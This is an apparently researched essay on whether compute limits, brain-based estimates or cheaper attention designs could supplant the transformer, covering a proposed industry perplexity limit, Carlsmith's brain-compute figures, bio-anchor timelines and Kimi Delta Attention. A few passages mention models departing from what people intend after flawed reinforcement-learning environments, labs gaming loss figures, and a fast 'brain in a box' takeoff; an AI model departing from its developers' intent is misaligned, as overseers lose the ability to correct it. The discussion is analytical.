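
The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growth in training compute will slow after 2027–2029 from about 4× a year to 1.5×, which is three to four times slower on a logarithmic scale. The lower rate is roughly what better chips would provide if budgets stopped growing. Epoch AI also expects no sudden stop, since labs could keep adding chips for years with flat investment and train new models on the chips they already have.

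A compute shortage would make better methods account for a larger share of progress even if researchers became no more inventive. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that software efficiency triples each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, software provides 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows only 1.5-fold, software provides 73%, though total progress is slower. A shortage would force a change of method only if it also made researchers find new methods sooner, or made labs adopt ones they would otherwise have ignored.

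### Does scarcity breed invention?

The usual evidence that a shortage can change methods comes from China, where US export controls limit which chips labs can buy. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese labs have published much of the recent work on efficient attention, including DeepSeek's MLA, which shrinks the KV cache, and designs from Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek also introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute.

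This may be because a lab with little compute has to look for ways to use much less of it, even risky ones. A lab with a huge training run has more to lose if an untested idea fails, so it may prefer a method it trusts.

But Epoch AI thinks a shortage is more likely to slow invention. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a shortage means fewer and smaller experiments. The richest labs can also hire away the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

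Neither list of inventions is a fair sample, because labs choose what to publish. DeepSeek describes its designs in detail, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the response time of GPT-5.6 grows with the square of the length of the text, but that Claude 5's grows almost in proportion to the length. Anthropic may have an efficient form of attention that it has never published. (There are other possible explanations. The rest of a transformer's work grows in proportion to length, and can hide the cost of attention until texts become very long.)

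Timing would be better evidence than a count of papers. If the shortage caused the inventions, Chinese labs should have increased their output of them after the controls tightened, and by more than equally open labs that could still buy chips. The inventions should also fit the shortage, so a lab that lacks memory should find more ways to save memory than to reduce arithmetic. Outsiders could also measure the speed and cost of closed models. If those models were as economical as the Chinese ones, selective publication would explain most of the pattern.

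Even if a shortage of compute does change methods, it might not produce a successor to the transformer. MLA and GRPO make existing methods more efficient, which is what a lab short of compute needs most urgently. A new architecture takes longer to yield benefits and may need large experiments to show that it works.

### When OpenAI's pre-training stalled

OpenAI is an example of what can happen when one route to progress is blocked. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. OpenAI's own measurements fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began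 improving again with GPT-5.3.

OpenAI changed its method during this period, but a shortage of compute probably wasn't the main reason. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had problems with pre-training that it later fixed, while Google, Anthropic and xAI were still making significant gains from larger pre-training runs. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, instead says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that labs paused because reasoning offered better returns for the time being. On either account, OpenAI moved to a new stage of training but kept the transformer.

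### A limit that labs agree on

Labs could also create a bottleneck deliberately. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on November 22 that AI developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

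A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, which is essentially the loss. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that this figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models.

Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

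A perplexity limit would affect research differently from a chip shortage because it restricts the result of pre-training, not the compute used. A lab at the limit could not use more chips or a better architecture to lower its loss. It would still want an architecture that reached the same loss with less compute, since it could use the rest for reinforcement learning. But a design whose main advantage was a lower loss at very large scale would lose much of its value.

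Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes. First, loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on a general ability index, against o3's 149, so a limit could stop the weaker model first. Second, labs could make their loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, a limit on pre-training alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

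In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pre-training, scores on Epoch AI's general index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a compute limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

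The true figure could be higher or lower. Labs under a limit would move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, which could then improve faster than it did in Ivanov's data. But some of these open-weight models may have improved through distillation from stronger closed models, which a limit would also hold back.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but they also warn that labs would keep discovering better pre-training algorithms without using them while it was in force. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pre-training algorithms too, which would block work on new architectures much more directly than the limit itself.

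They also point out that a company might stop training its models mainly to predict the next token and instead train them to fill in hidden words, as some text diffusion models do. Such a model could be very capable and still have a poor perplexity score, and it would be unclear whether the company had cheated. A limit based on next-token prediction would give labs a reason to try other training objectives, even ones they would not have chosen for efficiency.

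## What does the cost of simulating neurons tell us?

Shortages of chips, power and money would matter much less if a machine could learn with as little energy and data as a person does. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sutskever bases his case for a new paradigm on how few examples people need to learn. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how much computation the brain does, as a guide to how much an AI system would need.

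We can estimate the computation needed to do what a brain does by any method that works, or the computation needed to imitate the brain's cells, including a lot of chemistry that may have nothing to do with thinking. The second estimate can be millions of times larger than the first.

### Enough computation to do what a brain does

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, and makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to spike. The strength of a synapse plays much the same role as a parameter in an artificial network.

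Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, multiplied the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the arithmetic needed to represent its effect:

low estimate: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high estimate: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

These low firing rates are plausible because spikes use a lot of energy, even though some neurons can spike more than 100 times a second. According to a calculation that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several older estimates were correspondingly higher because they assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second.

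One FLOP per spike is enough if a synapse simply adds its strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. The allowance of 100 FLOP also covers the rise and fall of this effect over several milliseconds, for which another researcher allotted 40 FLOP, and leaves some room for mechanisms nobody understands yet.

A simulation also has to compute when each neuron spikes. The simplest common models take 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ in total. Both fit within the range, and Carlsmith thinks the compute needed for learning probably does too.

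He concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He is a philosopher by training and warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. Many published estimates agree with his, but most of them also multiply synapses by spikes, so an error in that method would affect them too. Eric Drexler made a more independent estimate by comparing AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar jobs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists his result as less than 10¹⁵.

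Carlsmith thinks 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. An H100, a chip from 2022, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, twice his central estimate for the brain. Fifty H100s would reach the top of his range.

An H100 uses far more power than the brain, at 700 watts compared with 20. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 18 times as many as an H100. At the bottom of the range of estimates for the brain's computation, the H100 would be more efficient. At the top, the brain would do 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, slightly more than the estimated ceiling for CMOS chips. The brain's low power use therefore comes mostly from its hardware, which neuromorphic chips try to copy, and a better learning algorithm would not bring that saving to a GPU.

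### Memory is harder to match than arithmetic

Carlsmith deliberately left memory out of his estimate, but a real machine would have to store information for every synapse. One study he cites found that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing this much would take 1,250 to 12,500 chips, even though one chip could do the arithmetic in his central estimate.

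In theory, bandwidth is less of a problem. If each spike arriving at a synapse requires reading one byte, the machine has to read 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second, the combined bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s. In practice it would need more H100s, because chips reach their full bandwidth only when they read long stretches of memory, and the synapses receiving spikes are scattered across memory. The brain avoids this problem by storing each synapse's strength where it is used.

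A machine may need far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, 1% of the lowest estimate of the human brain's synapse count, and it can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person. Either a parameter can hold much more information than a synapse, or people use most of their synapses for something other than this kind of knowledge. The synapse count is a poor guide to model size in either case.

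### A lifetime against a training run

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or almost 32 years, with a range of 10²² to 10²⁶. GPT-4's training compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be about 20 times the central estimate. Labs rarely publish training compute for their newest models, but if the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold a year since GPT-4's release, one in late 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 4,000 times the central estimate for the brain and 40 times the highest.

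So frontier models have probably used much more computation than any human learner. If they still generalise worse than people, as Sutskever argues, a simple shortage of training compute can't be the reason.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because some of the 4,000 lifetimes were spent on a range of subjects that a person does not learn in those 32 years, including law, medicine, organic chemistry and fifty languages. But this breadth doesn't explain why a model needs so many examples within a single subject.

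### What it costs to copy the cells

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out the cost of imitating a human brain in a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It depends almost entirely on how much detail matters:

| What the simulation follows | FLOP/s | Memory, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
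| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| Where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected the necessary detail to lie somewhere from the second row to the fourth. Those rows differ in cost by a factor of ten million. (The second may also be too low. Carlsmith points out that the roadmap's own method gives 10¹⁹.)

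The roadmap predicted that a million dollars would buy enough processing power for the second row in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, so 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 8-bit precision cost about $6 million. If the processing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, that cost will fall to $1 million in about 2030. These figures cover only arithmetic. The simulation would also need 8,000 terabytes of memory, which is as much as 100,000 H100s have.

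### One neuron, seven layers

The best-known evidence for high estimates is a 2021 paper by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They took a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, fed random inputs to its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. Predicting them well required a network of five to eight layers.

Carlsmith calculated that a seven-layer version of the network would need about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to simulate one neuron. Simulating 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate for the whole brain. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a synapse's effect depend on the surrounding voltage. When the researchers removed the receptors' contribution, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

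Human neurons may be even harder to simulate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) repeats the test on models of human and rat cells. The artificial network predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron at every network depth tried.

But simulating something can take much more computation than it could usefully do itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict but nobody could use as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing neurons directly by trying to teach a living one a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that single neurons are powerful computers. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on his report, was very sceptical that the test would work.

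The imitation also takes far less computation now. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial neuron with built-in memory that fades at several different speeds, as a real cell's does. It matches the same kind of detailed model with a few thousand parameters, where the earlier networks needed millions. With 5,000 parameters, each used once per millisecond, it would take about 10⁷ FLOP/s, so a whole brain would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times less than the seven-layer estimate. Most of the original computation went into making a general-purpose network learn something that a better-suited design has built in.

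### Does a neuron need its complexity?

Several simpler models predict neurons' responses surprisingly well. In results Carlsmith collected, a two-layer network from 2003 explained 94% of the variation in a detailed neuron model's responses, and a single layer explained 82%. A 2018 model with only one non-linear step predicted over 90% of another cell's voltage when the inputs resembled those in a living brain. Beniaguev and colleagues used random inputs and required millisecond precision, so they may have measured complexity that a brain seldom uses.

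A neuron's shape also limits how much computation is needed to simulate it. The neuron receives its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, and each branch can transform its inputs before passing them on. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a single non-linear step taking 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each handle 100 inputs and apply a step of their own before the final one, the total rises to only 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of them than there are inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

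That is reassuring for an estimate that assumes every input is updated at every moment. Carlsmith's estimate counts only spikes, which are rare, so a machine that had to recalculate 100 dendritic branches every millisecond could need 100 times as much compute as he estimates. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about what determines when a neuron spikes.

A complicated neuron can also perform a simple computation. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (Moldwin and Segev, 2020) trained a detailed model of a cortical neuron as a perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes or no. The model sorted up to 2,000 patterns into two groups with accuracy comparable to a perceptron's. This shows only that the cell can work as a perceptron, since a harder task might have used more of its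 mechanisms.

*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds networks from neurons with fading memory and varies the complexity of each neuron separately from the number of neurons. As its title states, the benefit of matching a network's wiring to the layout of the senses depends on how much each neuron can compute. If that is also true in brains, nobody can judge how useful a neuron's complexity is without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

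### The largest simulations

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain have existed for two decades. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion simple neurons on a cluster of 27 processors, which took 50 days to produce one second of activity. Storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated them at every step. In 2013 Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion neurons. Fudan University's Digital Brain (2024) simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. It reproduced patterns seen in brain scans but did not think like a person.

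The most detailed large-scale simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a model of the entire mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of connected compartments, which puts it in the third row of Sandberg and Bostrom's table. It ran 32 times slower than real time, according to GeekWire. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, said that models this detailed are often thousands of times slower.

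Fugaku can do 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so simulating one second of mouse cortex activity took at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Scaling up from 10 million neurons to 100 billion gives at most 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, about 14 times Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for this level of detail. The actual gap is probably smaller, because programs like this rarely reach a supercomputer's top speed.

Carlsmith's method gives an estimate five million times lower for the same piece of brain. At up to one spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike, its 26 billion synapses need at most 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. One H100 could supply hundreds of times that, and its memory could hold the whole cortex at one byte per synapse. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, anyone with a single GPU has enough hardware for the mental abilities of a mouse's cortex but lacks the program to produce them.

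The Fugaku model doesn't supply that program. Its synapses don't change with experience, so it can't learn, and it leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Arkhipov thinks a model of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but he says that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power was clearly not the obstacle. Simulations of fruit flies have been more successful. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of more than 125,000 fly neurons into a simple spiking model. It correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming,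 though this is still far from reproducing everything a fly does.

### From the brain to a new paradigm

Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a much better method exists. Steven Byrnes also says how little hardware such a method would need.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes, which he narrows to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second. He argues that a machine would need to run the brain's learning algorithm but not imitate its cells, and that ordinary chips can do many things more directly than neurons can. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" on the computing power needed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm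 efficient.

This estimate is for running the system. If training it took a billion seconds of experience at the same rate, the total would be 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. A hundred H100s at full speed could do that in six days. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes finds the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario much more plausible than most AI safety researchers do. In that scenario, a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. On this view, the next breakthrough would be a new paradigm that could produce AGI without most of the industry's computers, though they would still be useful for running many copies of it.

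One reader objected that the RTX 4090 reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, while spikes are sparse and most synapses are inactive at any moment. This is a serious objection. Reading one byte for each of 10¹⁴ spikes per second requires a bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second, and the card can read about one. Its 24 gigabytes of memory would also hold less than a thousandth of the brain's synapses. Byrnes's estimate can still be right, but only if a still undiscovered algorithm works with far fewer stored numbers than the brain has and uses each one many times after reading it.

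Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, gave a much higher estimate for the brain of 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he thought computers would not reach this century. Byrnes's reply, *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, treats how much compute brain-like algorithms need as an open question. Byrnes noted that two of the most brain-like image-recognition programs seemed to need a lot of compute to scale up, but he did not think this was much evidence, since neither had received industrial investment. Computing power has grown faster than Dettmers expected. About 500,000 H100s can do 10²¹ operations per second in 8-bit precision, and chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million by the end of 2025. Even if Dettmers is right about the brain, the largest companies could afford enough chips to do that many operations per second.

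### Evolution's share of the work

Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the newborn's brain, so a single lifetime may be the wrong comparison for a training run. Estimates of the total computation that nervous systems performed over that time exceed 10⁴⁰ FLOP, more than two trillion times the largest training run in the extrapolation above.

However, evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Storing the strength of every synapse in the brain, at one byte each, would take at least 100,000 times as much space, so the genome can't list them. It can contain rules for wiring the brain, a way of learning, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. In machine-learning terms, evolution supplied something closer to an architecture and a training method than to a trained model.

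This supports Byrnes's position on how much compute a brain-like learner needs to run, but not on how much it would take to find one. People might find one with far less search than evolution needed, because they can study brains and reason about designs, but the brain's low compute use is not evidence that they will.

The genome can also hold far more built-in structure than the code that trains a small transformer, which takes a few thousand lines and well under a megabyte. A foal walks within hours of birth, so it must have inherited more than a general way of learning. If people learn quickly because of one general principle, a researcher might discover it in a single breakthrough, but there may be no single idea to find if they depend on thousands of specific adaptations for faces, objects, language and other people's intentions.

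Pre-training gives a language model something like the inheritance that evolution gives people. After reading trillions of tokens, the model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If pre-training corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood, comparing all of its data with one person's experience exaggerates the gap. Some gap remains because people have to learn skills such as Python programming from their own experience, since evolution didn't train them on those skills.

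### How much data does a person get?

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day (a generous figure, made up for illustration) takes in about 330 million words in 30 years. The model in the opening example was trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly 5,000 times as much text, and the largest models are trained on more.

The comparison reverses if we count sensory input. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each carried only one bit per second, two eyes would deliver 250 terabytes over a billion seconds, while 2 trillion tokens of text take up around 8 terabytes. People can also choose what to look at, ask questions and try things out, so they may learn more per bit than they would from a fixed collection of text.

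Most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, though, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. People who have been blind from birth also learn language and mathematics well, so large amounts of visual data can't be what makes human learning efficient. The difference in how much text people and models learn from is still the best evidence that a better way of learning exists, but it gives no reason to think that this better way excludes the transformer.

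### A forecast built on the brain

Ajeya Cotra used these estimates to predict when AI would transform the world. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated the training compute required from several biological "anchors", including the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, the computation done over the whole of evolution and, in between, the compute needed to train a network that does as much computation as the brain. The amount of training such a network needed depended on whether it had to learn tasks that last seconds, hours or years. Cotra weighted the anchors and calculated when effective compute would reach them.

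Cotra's best guess for the median date was 2050, with 2040 as an aggressive estimate and 2090 as a conservative one, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. These dates now look late. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributed the error mostly to underestimated software progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated the rate at 200%, which means tripling each year.

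Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on that one benchmark, and she expected slower progress towards an AI that nobody could test yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Astral Codex Ten suggests that she should have raised the rate instead, since AlexNet's task was already easy and efficiency improves faster on hard tasks.

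Small differences in a yearly rate become large over decades. Cotra's model and a 2023 update of it had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, and the later data gave 10.7-fold. Suppose that reaching AGI took a trillion times the effective compute of 2020:

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| As the forecasts assumed | 3.6 | 2042 |
| With only training compute corrected | 4.7 | 2038 |
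| With only software corrected | 8.3 | 2033 |
| With both corrected | 10.7 | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate of software progress alone removes most of the error. John Crox put the newer figures into the 2023 version of the model and got 2030 as the date for AGI. Astral Codex Ten points out that this matches current opinion. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't test the model, because AGI has not arrived and current opinion could also be wrong. The threefold rate is uncertain because estimates of software progress differ widely.

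The brain estimates had much less influence on the date. Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, but effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year crosses it in four years. At the rate Cotra expected, it would have taken seven.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the approach at the time. He expected that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, people would find another paradigm first, making the brain's computation irrelevant. He was right that the date was too late, but so far deep learning has improved faster than Cotra assumed without a successor to the transformer.

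## Can cheaper replacements for attention match the transformer?

The most advanced rivals to the transformer change much less than Sutskever or LeCun has in mind. They still predict text one token at a time and keep most of the transformer's parts, replacing only attention, the part that makes long texts take a lot of computation to process. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses such a replacement in about three quarters of its layers. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks the model behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

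### From attention to a running state

Softmax is the step that makes attention expensive. To turn scores into weights that add up to one, the model has to compare the newest token's query with every earlier key, so it has to keep all the keys. If we drop the softmax and the scaling, the output for token t is a plain sum over the tokens so far:

yₜ = Σ (kᵢ · qₜ) vᵢ, for i from 1 to t

The query is the same in every term, so we can take it out of the sum:

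yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The state Sₜ is a d × d grid of numbers if keys and values have d numbers each. For every new token, the model adds one product to the state and then multiplies the state by the query. It never uses the old keys and values again. This takes about n·d² operations instead of n²·d, which is hundreds of times fewer when the text has 100,000 tokens and d is 128.

Many versions of linear attention first pass queries and keys through some function and divide the result by a running total. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a recurrent network with a state of d² + d numbers. An LSTM, another recurrent network, has to train token by token because it applies a non-linear step between one state and the next. Linear attention has no such step, so software can combine the updates for a whole block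 of tokens and run them in parallel.

### Forgetting and correcting

Plain linear attention can only add to its state, so it can't overwrite a value that changes. Suppose a program sets x to 3 and later to 5, and the model uses the same key k, of length 1, for x both times. The state holds 3k after the first assignment and 8k after the second, so a query for x returns 8 instead of 5.

The delta rule fixes this. The model first looks up what the state returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference. In the example, the lookup returns 3, the difference is 2, and after the update a query returns 5. In general,

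Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

where βₜ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error to correct. With a β of 0.5, the query would return 4.

Gated DeltaNet, a design from late 2024, also multiplies the old state by a number αₜ between 0 and 1 at each step, so that old information fades. A stored item loses half its strength in 69 tokens if α is 0.99, and in about 6,900 if α is 0.9999. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the replacement in Kimi K3, gives each dimension of the key its own α, so a single head can keep some information briefly and other information for a long time. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA becomes Gated DeltaNet if all those values are equal.

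All of these designs update their state using the form Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + new information. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares them by the matrix Aₜ, which determines what happens to the old state. I denotes the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged.

| Design | Aₜ | Effect on the old state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | I | Keeps everything |
| Mamba-2 | αₜI | Fades everything at one rate |
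| DeltaNet | I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ | Erases what the new key pointed to |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | Fades at one rate and erases |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Diag(αₜ) | Fades at many rates and erases |

Mamba-2 comes from a different line of research, state-space models, which start from an equation for a state s that changes continuously, ds/dt = As + Bx, where x is the input. Over a time step Δ, this equation multiplies the old state by e^(AΔ), which is the Aₜ in the table. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) shows that the KDA matrix, with its usual settings, can also be written as e^(AΔ), with an A that makes every part of the state decay, so the two lines of research have arrived at nearly the same layer.

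### Memory for a million tokens

Kimi K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens. According to Moonshot AI, it has 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use a form of attention. Each KDA head keeps one 128 × 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. With 96 heads, a KDA layer stores about 1.6 million numbers, regardless of the text's length.

The other 24 layers use latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced. Each of these layers compresses a token into one short vector, stores that instead of separate keys and values for every head, and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed. In K3 the vector has 512 numbers, according to the configuration SemiAnalysis lists. Separate keys and values for 96 heads would take 24,576 numbers.

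The table gives the memory for one million-token document if a 93-layer model of this shape used each design, at two bytes per number.

| Design | Memory |
|---|---|
| Full attention, separate keys and values for all 96 heads | 4,600 GB |
| Full attention, 8 shared sets of keys and values | 380 GB |
| Latent attention in all 93 layers | 95 GB |
| Kimi K3's mixture | 25 GB |
| KDA in all 93 layers | 0.3 GB |

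Compression within attention saves much more memory here than KDA does. Latent attention cuts the first figure 48-fold, and replacing three quarters of the layers with KDA cuts the result a little under fourfold. The attention layers that are left use almost all of K3's 25 gigabytes, so better recurrent layers could hardly reduce that total. KDA saves no memory on texts shorter than about 3,000 tokens, because a KDA layer's state is as large as a latent cache of that length.

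### What a fixed-size state loses

KDA in every layer would need only 0.3 gigabytes, but no state of fixed size can hold every detail of a text that keeps getting longer. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values, while a list of n random bits can take 2ⁿ. If n is larger than b, at least two lists must leave the model in the same state, and the model will then give the same answers about both, even where they differ. To recall any item from any list, the memory has to grow in proportion to the list, as attention's cache does.

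Stored items start to interfere with one another long before a head reaches its storage limit, even though real text is more predictable than random bits and so needs less storage. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another. Once a head stores more items than that, some keys overlap, and a query for one item also brings back parts of others.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small models could look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. A transformer was nearly perfect at every list length. A model made only of Gated DeltaNet layers was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, compared with 50% for guessing.

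The effect also appears in real documents. Siems and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some with KDA in every layer and others with full attention in every fourth layer. The full-attention layers raised the score for extracting facts from web pages from 50% to 65%, and on a similar test with regulatory documents from 30% to 65%. The average over nine common tests of language and reasoning was almost the same, 54.1% without full attention and 53.9% with it, so a lab that looked only at that average would have missed the benefit.

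### What a running state can do that attention can't

Recurrent layers are better than attention at following a long series of changes, such as the position of the ball in a shell game as the cups are swapped. Merrill and colleagues tested this with short programs that repeatedly reassign variables. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the programs grew longer, while Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, stayed nearly perfect.

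They had doubled the allowed range of β. Suppose the state holds two items and the key points along the difference between them. The update replaces both items with their average when β is 1 and swaps them when β is 2. Without the wider range, accuracy on the longest programs fell to about 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The transformer's failure is also provable, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence, so it can't track five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single pass. A reasoning model can partly avoid the problem by writing down the objects' positions after each swap.

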